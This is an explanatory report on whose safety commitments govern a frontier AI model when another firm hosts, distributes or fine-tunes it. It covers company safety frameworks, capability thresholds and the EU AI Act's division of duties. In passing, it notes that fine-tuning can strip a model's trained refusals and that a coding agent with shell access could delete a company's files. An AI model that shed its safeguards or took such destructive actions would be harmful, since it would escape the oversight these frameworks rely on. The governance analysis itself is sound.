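# Whose safety commitments apply when one firm deploys another firm's frontier model

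## The firms involved and the kinds of safety commitment

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies train such models. Many more use them, including cloud companies that sell access to them, software firms that build products on them, and some firms that train them further for their own purposes. The published commitments on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, come mainly from the companies that train the models. Whether those commitments still apply when another firm runs the model, and which firm has to keep them, depends on which firms are involved in providing the model to the user.

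Some banks give their programmers coding agents, products in which a model reads a body of code, edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Goldman Sachs, for example, limits Anthropic's Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). GitHub Copilot lets customers choose among models from several companies. According to GitHub's published list of where each model runs, the Claude models run on servers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Anthropic. A bank programmer's request can therefore go through GitHub to AWS, where a model that Anthropic trained answers it, without Anthropic receiving the request.

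Anthropic is the developer here, the firm that trained the original model. AWS and GitHub are both deploying firms, since each puts another firm's model to use. AWS is also a distributor: it sells its own customers access to the model. If GitHub trained Claude further it would be a modifier, but in this example it does not. The bank is GitHub's customer. (The EU AI Act has legal labels of its own, provider and deployer, and the bank, which uses the product in its professional work, would be the deployer.)

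### Models, systems and further training

A model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the product built around a model. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT as an example of a model, ChatGPT as a system that adds a chat interface to it, and Microsoft's Copilot as a different system built on the same model. Under the EU AI Act, too, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system.

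The tools in a coding agent matter a good deal for safety. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the tools that Cursor, a firm that sells a coding agent, gives its model to read and edit files, run shell commands and search the web. A model with command-line access can delete a company's files, which it could not do if it only answered questions.

Safeguards can be part of the model or separate from it. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and that training stays in the weights wherever they are deployed, unless further training removes it. Request filters and usage monitoring are separate software that some firm has to run. GitHub, for example, runs its own content filters on Copilot's prompts and outputs, including prompts sent to Claude and the outputs it returns.

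Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples, so that its weights change. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, identify two ways in which this can raise risk: it can make the model more capable, or it can weaken the safety features that the developer put in. A developer might train a model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, for instance, and a modifier might override that training. The modifier need not intend any harm, since an improvement made for a legitimate purpose may also serve a dangerous one. (Their term "downstream developer" is wider than "modifier". It also covers scaffolding, which means building tools and prompts around a model whose weights stay the same.)

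Further training can be very large. Cursor built its coding model, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Cursor first continued the model's general training on a large amount of data, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported a Cursor vice president's statement that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base model. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much computation as Moonshot had, far more than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

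Regulators measure this computation by counting the floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Meyers and colleagues set out the EU's two thresholds. Training above 10^23 FLOP is one indication that a model which generates text, or turns text into images or video, counts as general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times more, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and treats it as a model with systemic risk.

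A FLOP count is appealing because a firm can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. The European Commission concedes it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and Meyers and colleagues expect it to become a less reliable one as fine-tuning and smaller specialised models improve. Whoever modifies a model may also not know how much computation the original developer used.

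### Four arrangements

A deploying firm's options with a model depend largely on who holds the weights. The weights are open if the developer has published them for anyone to download, and closed otherwise.

| Arrangement | Who can see use | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deploying firm calls the developer's own service | Developer and deploying firm | Developer | Developer for everyone; deploying firm for its own customers |
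| The deploying firm gets access through a distributor | Distributor and deploying firm; developer only if the distributor shares data | Developer, by supplying a new version | Distributor; deploying firm for its own customers; developer by agreement with the distributor |
| The deploying firm runs the weights on its own servers | Deploying firm | Deploying firm if the weights are open; developer, through updates, if they are closed | Deploying firm; developer only if it keeps a connection or a contractual right |
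| A modifier trains open weights further | Modifier and any host it hires | Modifier | Modifier and any host it hires |

A developer that can see how its model is used may not keep a record of that use. For most Claude models, GitHub has a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic, under which Anthropic answers prompts on its own servers and keeps no copy. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5 to Copilot on June 9, 2026, however, it told customers that Anthropic would hold prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run classifiers that detect harmful use. Three days later, following an announcement by Anthropic, GitHub suspended the model across all of Copilot. Other Claude models stayed available, but a bank that relied on Fable 5 could not have kept using it there. The successor model, Fable 5.1, also requires retention by default, though GitHub (2026) offers an exception to some large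 customers.

Amazon distributes other firms' models through its Bedrock service. The developer gives Amazon the model, and Amazon copies it into accounts that its own staff operate and the developer cannot enter. For the Fable models, AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic, the developer, makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the content. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also suspend a customer's access to any model if the customer breaks the applicable terms, and it uses automated checks to look for breaches of the developers' use policies as well as its own. The developer's own ability to cut off access seems to depend more on its agreement with Amazon than on technical control.

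Closed weights can also leave the developer's premises. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two ways of running Google's Gemini models in a customer's own data centre. In one, Google manages the software on the customer's hardware. In the other, the model runs on hardware from Google with no outside connection, so Google presumably cannot monitor its use or withdraw it remotely.

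A developer that releases a model's weights openly no longer controls how other firms run it. GitHub and Microsoft run Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code on their own infrastructure and send no prompts to Moonshot. GitHub warns that this model may be less aligned than the others in Copilot, with an elevated risk of harmful output, and tells customers to conduct their own evaluations before they enable it. Some customers, such as a bank's technology department, may be poorly placed to do that.

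Real arrangements are often more complicated than the four rows. Moonshot stated that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks, a company that hosts both training and use (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). So a third firm may hold the modified model, and a developer that publishes its weights may still have a contract with the firm using them. Copilot also includes Raptor mini, an OpenAI model that Microsoft fine-tuned, which makes Microsoft a modifier even though no open weights are involved.

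### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, describes a two-step "if-then" structure for these frameworks. The company first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable extreme harm if the model were released without extra safeguards. If it has, the company then assesses whether its added safeguards reduce the risk enough for release or further training.

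OpenAI, for example, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes the version in force in December 2025. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only a basic technical background in the field meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

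Unlike a FLOP threshold, which is based only on the compute used in training, a capability threshold depends on what the model can do, so applying it requires tests. The results describe only the version tested, and a firm that later modifies the model can change whether it meets the threshold.

METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine set capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development. Three of the twelve, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also host models that other firms trained.

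### What the companies agreed at Seoul

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023. Such frameworks became close to an industry norm on May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to publish one. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Neither Moonshot nor Cursor was among the original sixteen.

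The commitments cover deploying models as well as developing them. In the text that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, the signatories agree to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". They also agree to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

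The word "their" makes it unclear whether GitHub Copilot running on Claude counts as one of Microsoft's frontier AI systems. Microsoft signed the commitments and owns GitHub, but the text never mentions another firm's model and can be read either way. It refers to "models or systems" throughout, defines frontier AI to include highly capable general-purpose systems, and includes the context of deployment among the things companies should consider. These provisions would fit a firm that builds a powerful product on a model it did not train. But several of the detailed duties, such as assessing risk during training and securing unreleased weights, make sense mainly for a developer.

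The wording supports the broader reading, at least for a product as general and capable as the model inside it. But under the text each company writes its own framework, so in practice each signatory decides what "their" covers.

### Who can enforce what

The Seoul commitments are, by their own terms, voluntary. They name no body to check compliance and set no penalty. A signatory may change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons, and METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for revision. Outsiders can criticise a company that departs from its framework, but the framework alone gives them no power to make it comply.

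A public authority can enforce a statute whether or not the company still agrees to it. A statute can also turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The responsible authority may depend on whether it is a model or a system that is being supervised. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise AI systems, so different authorities can supervise Claude and a Copilot product built on it.

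A contract binds the firms that enter into it, and ordinarily only they can enforce it. It can bind firms that frameworks and statutes may not, because a developer can refuse access to a firm that rejects its terms. The retention rule for Fable 5 was passed on to other firms in this way. Anthropic made review a condition of Amazon's access, and Amazon blocks requests from customers who have not accepted it. GitHub leaves the model off by default for business customers and treats an administrator's decision to enable it as acknowledgement that Anthropic will retain data. A bank that buys its coding agent from GitHub can therefore be bound by a safeguard that Anthropic designed.

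## What company safety frameworks say about other firms' models

In their published frameworks, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments mostly read the word "their" narrowly. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI commit to assessing the models they make. Microsoft also screens another firm's model if Microsoft has retrained it heavily. On the most natural reading, none of the four commits to assessing another firm's unmodified model against its own capability thresholds before offering it to customers.

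### Amazon

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* cites the Seoul commitments but applies only to "frontier models developed by Amazon". Its central promise has the same limit. Amazon will not deploy a frontier model it developed if the model exceeds the risk thresholds and lacks appropriate safeguards.

Amazon tests its own models during training and before deployment, first to find the limits of what they can do and then to see whether the safeguards hold. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the mitigations and decides whether to go ahead. Amazon retests a deployed model before any major update that could make it meaningfully more capable.

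Amazon's framework requires none of this for a Claude model on Bedrock, even if the model is more capable than anything Amazon has trained. Amazon may well examine Claude in other ways before selling access to it, and it describes the framework as one part of a wider responsible AI programme. But a customer who assumes that the framework covers the models on Bedrock would be wrong about Claude.

### Which models Microsoft screens

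The scope of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026 version) is less clear. It depends on two commitments to run an initial screening, which Microsoft calls a leading indicator assessment. The first covers "any model that is in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", and the framework lists the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as examples. The second applies when Microsoft substantially fine-tunes "first- or third-party models". Fine-tuning is substantial if it uses more than a third as much computation as training the base model did.

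The first sentence is better read as covering only Microsoft's own models, though its wording leaves some doubt. Taken literally, it would also cover any Claude or GPT model that falls under one of those laws, and Microsoft would have to screen each one it offers in Copilot. But Microsoft introduces the screening as something it does to its own most advanced models. It screens during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training and again before deployment, which it could hardly do with a model that Anthropic trains. The rule on fine-tuning third-party frontier models would also add little if the first sentence already covered them all. And in the passages on loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft".

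An unmodified Claude model in Copilot therefore most likely gets no screening under Microsoft's framework, while a heavily retrained one does. If the base model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Microsoft has to screen its modified version once fine-tuning exceeds one third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission uses the same one-third test for when a modifier takes on a developer's legal duties. If the base figure is unknown, Microsoft uses a default threshold for third-party frontier models of one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This default is cautious for very large base models. For one that took 10^26 FLOP, the ordinary rule would allow ten times as much fine-tuning before screening.

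Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 using roughly three times the base model's computation, which is about nine times the level that triggers screening under Microsoft's framework. If Microsoft had done the same retraining, it would have had to screen the resulting model.

But someone modifying a model may be able to remove its refusals with far less computation than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) warned that fine-tuning would probably make safeguards easy to bypass or remove. Anthropic thought a model might never pass its red-teaming tests, in which testers act as attackers, if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. Microsoft's share of the computation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has become dangerous, though it is a reasonable guide to who made it.

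### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The first version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had no rule about fine-tuning other firms' models. Under that version, Microsoft screened any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or that it otherwise expected might have them. A model had frontier capabilities if it significantly exceeded the best existing performance in one general ability, such as software engineering, or if it beat the best existing performance in most general abilities.

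The 2026 version extends coverage of other firms' models only in part. Its legal definitions also bring in smaller models, since the EU presumption of systemic risk starts at a tenth of Microsoft's old compute figure. But it drops the old test, which depended on what Microsoft was trying to do and what it expected to result. Under that test, a Microsoft team that tuned another firm's model to be the best coding model in existence would have been optimising for frontier capabilities, however little computation it used. In its change log, Microsoft explains the new scope as an alignment with regulation. Outsiders can check the new rule more easily, but Microsoft has given up a judgment that could have caught effective modifications made with little computation.

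### From screening to release

Microsoft first screens models with benchmarks of general abilities, including scientific and mathematical reasoning, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering, rather than tests of weapons or hacking skills. It treats high scores as an early warning. It accepts a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so that improvement remains visible. It repeats the screening at least every six months for the models in scope, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

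A model that shows frontier capabilities gets a deeper assessment. Testers measure the dangerous capabilities themselves and try to elicit the model's full abilities by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or having several agents work together. They may also consider protections outside the model and how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. It added loss of control and harmful manipulation in 2026 but has not yet set levels for them. The 2025 version of the framework required a new deeper assessment at least every six months, while the current version requires one after a material change in the model's risk profile, such as significant fine-tuning.

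Microsoft may deploy the model with appropriate safeguards if it is rated low or medium. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add mitigations and reassess the model until the rating falls to medium or below, and it commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating that far. The Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. Staff who recommend release must argue that the mitigations are adequate, the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and customers will have the documentation they need for safe use. The original developer has no role in this procedure, even when the model is a retrained version of its own.

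Models outside the framework still undergo some review. Microsoft describes a broader governance programme, which also involves evaluation and mitigation, for the AI models and systems it develops and deploys. These appear to include products built on other firms' models. However, only the framework contains the published risk levels and the promise to pause.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it meets legal requirements. When it published the second, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the first "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer framework applies to models that meet the Californian or EU legal definition and that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also covers some internal use.

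An OpenAI model that customers reach through Microsoft stays in scope because it is still OpenAI's model. OpenAI also commits to considering a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. It is less clear whether use through Microsoft could require OpenAI to update the model's risk report. One example OpenAI gives of a reason to update is that the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" have materially increased the risk. "Use" may cover what happens in Microsoft's products, but the integrations mentioned are into OpenAI's own systems. Another example is a serious incident, so harm in a partner's product could lead to an update if OpenAI learned of it.

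### Anthropic's dropped clause on third-party environments

Anthropic once had a rule for cases where another firm deployed its models. Its 2025 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, the third of which, ASL-3, applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. For such a model, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse. It had to map the threats, layer its defences, test them with red-teaming, repair breaches quickly and monitor the results. A clause headed "Third-party environments" also required it to document how its models would meet these criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The same clause appeared in the standard on protecting model weights from theft.

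Under this clause, Anthropic had to explain how the whole arrangement met the standard, even if AWS ran different filters or kept different logs. If it could not, the policy required it to restrict deployment. The clause placed no duty on AWS, and Anthropic promised to publish only the key materials from its assessments, with sensitive information removed.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026, does not contain the clause. Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy that February, deciding that fixed lists of required controls were too rigid for future models. The rewrite removed the clause along with the detailed ASL-3 criteria. The change log describes the February version only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary elsewhere.

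The remaining commitments are more general. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must cover every model it has publicly deployed, with no exception for those that customers reach through a cloud company. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that screen for dangerous use. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, still reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. A reader could reasonably expect these protections to apply on AWS too, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to explain how they do.

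Anthropic's practice may not have changed much. Its review condition for the Fable models on Bedrock suggests that it still pushes its distributors to adopt safeguards. It also covers the requirements of particular laws in separate documents, which could contain a similar duty. Outsiders would struggle to find out from the Risk Reports, because Anthropic can redact details to honour contracts with third parties. It must disclose any such redaction and aims to give a brief reason.

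### Products with no framework behind them

Some firms that build on other companies' models have no safety framework. METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies includes Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia, as well as the large developers and cloud companies. It does not include Cursor, which built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, or Fireworks, which hosted Cursor's work. With Claude on Bedrock, by contrast, at least the developer's framework applies.

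Microsoft's framework presumably covers GitHub, as part of Microsoft, but the fine-tuning rule applies to another company's model in Copilot only if Microsoft has retrained it heavily. This matters most for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code. If the narrow reading of Microsoft's scope is right, and Moonshot has not adopted a framework since METR drew up its list, no company has promised to hold that model to a published threshold. In that case, the main check before a bank's programmers start using the model is GitHub's advice that customers should evaluate it themselves.

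### The joint Microsoft-OpenAI board

Microsoft and OpenAI once tried to review models together. In a submission to the UK government dated October 26, 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the two companies had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", so Microsoft's plan to put an OpenAI model into a product could itself trigger a review.

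Teams from the companies prepared detailed documents for the board, drawing on Microsoft's internal Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. The documents recorded how the companies had identified, measured and managed risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluation. Several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process by October 2023. After the process, Microsoft alone carried out a second review of the model inside the finished product.

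The arrangement let the deploying firm see the evidence before release and have a say in the decision, and it spared both companies from repeating each other's work. But Microsoft's description left out the thresholds and, more seriously, did not explain what would happen if one partner went ahead without approval. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. If the report is right, the joint process did not stop a deploying firm that already had the model from giving users access to it.

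It is unclear whether Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board still exists. Neither Microsoft's February 2026 framework nor OpenAI's May 2026 framework mentions it, and each company describes only its own chain of approval. In a joint statement with OpenAI on February 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that OpenAI's new funding and partners did not change the terms the two companies had published in October 2025. But a partnership can continue without a joint safety board, so customers should not count on there being one.

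### One model under three sets of cyber thresholds

The companies' thresholds also differ, so the same model can get different ratings. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In the past, OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. If Microsoft and Amazon each wanted to offer Astra and measured it against their own thresholds, they could reach different ratings.

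| Company and level | What the model can do | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Have strong safeguards in place before external deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |
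| Microsoft, High | Give a low-to-medium-skilled attacker meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Add mitigations until the rating falls to medium or low |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities; or enable well-resourced experts to use new strategies against hardened targets | Add mitigations until the rating falls to medium or low |
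| Amazon, single threshold | Enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Withhold the model until safeguards are adequate |

If Astra meets OpenAI's Critical definition, it would almost certainly be critical under Microsoft's framework and exceed Amazon's threshold. The ratings are more likely to differ one level below that, because OpenAI's definitions depend mostly on what the model can do by itself, while Microsoft's depend mostly on whom it would help. If Astra could automatically find and exploit useful flaws in ordinary business software but still needed an expert's help with the most hardened systems, OpenAI would rate it High. Microsoft might rate it critical, because a person with little skill could use it to exploit major vulnerabilities.

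The ratings also mean different things once a company has added safeguards. OpenAI rates the model's capability and separately assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. Microsoft rates the model again with its safeguards in place and requires the new rating to be low or medium. Both companies could therefore approve the same model with the same safeguards, while OpenAI rates it High and Microsoft rates it medium. A customer comparing the two labels might wrongly conclude that the companies disagreed about the danger.

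OpenAI's rating decides whether anyone outside the company gets Astra. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. On the narrow reading of Microsoft's framework, its thresholds would not apply, because OpenAI trained the model and Microsoft had not modified it. Microsoft could still decline to offer Astra, although unlike OpenAI it has not published the criteria for its decision. When the weights are closed, a customer gets the model through Copilot only if both firms agree, so the deploying firm can be stricter than the developer but not more lenient.

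Neither Anthropic's nor Amazon's main safety framework has a cyber threshold that applies to Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The 2025 version listed cyber operations only as a capability that needed further investigation. Amazon has a cyber threshold, but it does not apply to Claude because Amazon did not develop the model. Anthropic may address cyber risk in its legal compliance documents or usage rules.

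### Is the developer's assessment enough?

There is a good case for leaving these assessments to the developer. The developer can test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to test without safety mechanisms that could hide dangerous abilities. A distributor usually has only the finished model and may mistake a refusal for an inability. The developer can also test during training and change the model if the results are bad.

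Repeating a developer's safety tests would be expensive and often pointless. If AWS, Google and GitHub each tested Claude for biological weapons risks, they would compete for the same few experts and spread sensitive results among more people. They would also learn little that Anthropic did not already know, provided they all tested the same weights. Having a single assessor also makes each firm less likely to assume that another has done the testing.

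The weakness is that every deploying firm then depends on one company's judgment and internal organisation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, OpenAI moved its work on biological and cyber risk into the teams that build the systems. The article gives a fair argument for the change, that warnings from a separate team can be filed and never acted on. It also notes that OpenAI did hold a model back in August, but leaves open whether anyone will have the standing to act the next time a model reaches a critical threshold. The answer affects firms that offer OpenAI's models, but as far as the published frameworks show, those firms have no say in it.

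The main objection to relying on the developer is that tools and context change the risk. The developers partly concede this. OpenAI believes monitoring and other measures around the model may address harmful manipulation better than tests before release. It also treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may reveal more capability. Microsoft observes that persuasion risks often come from the particular deployment. A coding agent inside a bank, for example, may have access to the bank's code and perhaps its passwords, and Anthropic cannot test that combination in advance.

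The objection is much stronger for safeguards and access than for capabilities. Developers already test models with tools. OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks assumes a model that has them, and Microsoft's testers attach whatever tools will raise performance most. A careful developer will probably have tested whether a model can find unknown software flaws at all. But the developer mostly can't find out whether the filters work in a given product, which systems the agent can reach or who is using it, whereas the deploying firm knows or can find out.

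Microsoft's handling of GPT-4 in 2023 suggests how a developer and a deployer can divide safety work. Microsoft and OpenAI tested the model together, and Microsoft then tested Bing Chat, the search assistant built on it, for deliberate misuse and for problems in ordinary use. Microsoft released the product in stages, added filters and links to sources, and capped the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations could drift. Tests of GPT-4 alone would not have shown where to set that cap. When Microsoft hosted Llama 2, Meta's open model, for customers, it also turned on its own safety filters by default.

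A distributor could make a similar commitment for severe risks without repeating any biological weapons tests. Before release, it would confirm that the developer's assessment covers the version it plans to offer, and check that the tools, filters and users in its own product do not undermine the safeguards the assessment relied on. It would also publish the conditions under which it would refuse to release the model.

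## How the EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer

Each company decides which models its safety framework covers, but the EU AI Act assigns mandatory duties by legal role, which depends on what a firm does with a model or product. Articles 53 and 55 bind the provider of a general-purpose model, which is almost always the developer. Articles 25 and 26 bind the firms that build and use AI systems. In late 2026 the Commission can enforce the duties on models, but the strictest duties on systems do not start until December 2027.

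*Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) defines a provider as anyone who develops or commissions an AI system or model and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act applies the term "deployer" only to systems, not models, so a cloud company that only hosts Claude for its customers does not fit the definition.

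### What the developer owes

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has four duties, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on these models. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give separate documentation to downstream providers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

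One set of documentation, which the AI Office sees on request, covers the training process, the testing data, and the computation and energy used. The other, which downstream providers get without having to ask, covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, integration requirements, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The Commission's list does not include the results of tests for severe risks. A firm that builds on Claude can therefore expect to learn the model's technical specifications, but only the findings on biological weapons that Anthropic chooses to publish or other laws require it to publish.

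Article 55 adds four duties for the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The systemic risks include those from the model's use, and the Act makes no exception for use in another firm's product. Anthropic dropped its rule on third-party environments in 2026, but in the EU it still has to assess systemic risks from Claude's use in them.

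The cybersecurity duty is awkward to apply when another company hosts the model. When Claude runs on Amazon's servers, Anthropic still has the duty under Article 55 as the model's provider, and presumably has to meet it through its agreement with Amazon.

### One model in a recruitment tool

Suppose an American developer offers a model with systemic risk through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. A software firm in Lyon uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A retailer in Milan buys the tool and uses it to hire shop staff. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several cases of this kind.

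As the model's provider, the American firm must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, but it does not become responsible for the tool as a recruitment system.

The Lyon firm is a downstream provider, and its product is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The firm must manage the tool's risks throughout its life, check the quality of any data it trains or tests with, document the design, build in human oversight, and make the tool accurate and secure. Before selling it, the firm must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves. The Lyon firm is responsible for finding out if the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, since the developer could hardly test for that without knowing the job, the prompts or the applicants. The Lyon firm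 does not have to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

An exemption covers systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but a national authority can overrule that decision. A tool that ranks candidates is unlikely to qualify, because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

The Milan retailer is the deployer. Article 26 requires it to follow the tool's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, use suitable input data where it controls the data, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool in decisions about them. If the retailer has reason to think that the tool poses a risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the Lyon firm and the authorities. Article 26 does not require it to contact the American developer.

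| Firm | Role under the Act | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| American developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary, model evaluation, mitigation of systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Lyon software firm | Downstream provider, and provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, design for human oversight, accuracy and security of the tool, conformity assessment |
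| Milan retailer | Deployer of a high-risk system | Use according to instructions, human oversight, monitoring, logs, notice to applicants |
| Cloud company, if the Lyon firm buys access through one | No role as host of the model | A written agreement to help the Lyon firm comply, as a supplier to a high-risk system |

Annex III does not list software development, so a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot is not high-risk in ordinary use. If a bank's programmers use Copilot, neither GitHub nor the bank will owe the duties in the second and third rows, even after those duties take effect. Yet a coding agent seems more likely to contribute to a serious cyberattack than a tool that ranks shop assistants. The Act relies almost entirely on the model's provider to address that kind of harm.

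### When a firm takes over the provider's role

Under Article 25, a firm that puts its own name or trademark on another firm's high-risk system becomes the provider of that system. A staffing agency that sells the Lyon tool under its own brand would take on the Lyon firm's duties, although the two can divide the work differently by contract. The article has no equivalent rule for models. On a plain reading, a firm that renames another firm's unmodified model has neither developed nor commissioned it, so the original developer remains the provider.

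A firm also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a tool for screening outside applicants, then uses it to judge its own employees for promotion, feeding it attendance records and adding analysis of video recordings. Schnurr thinks this would probably count. The answer is less clear if the retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist or the vendor swaps in a newer model. Much depends on how broad the vendor made its original assessment, so vendors have some control over who pays for the next one.

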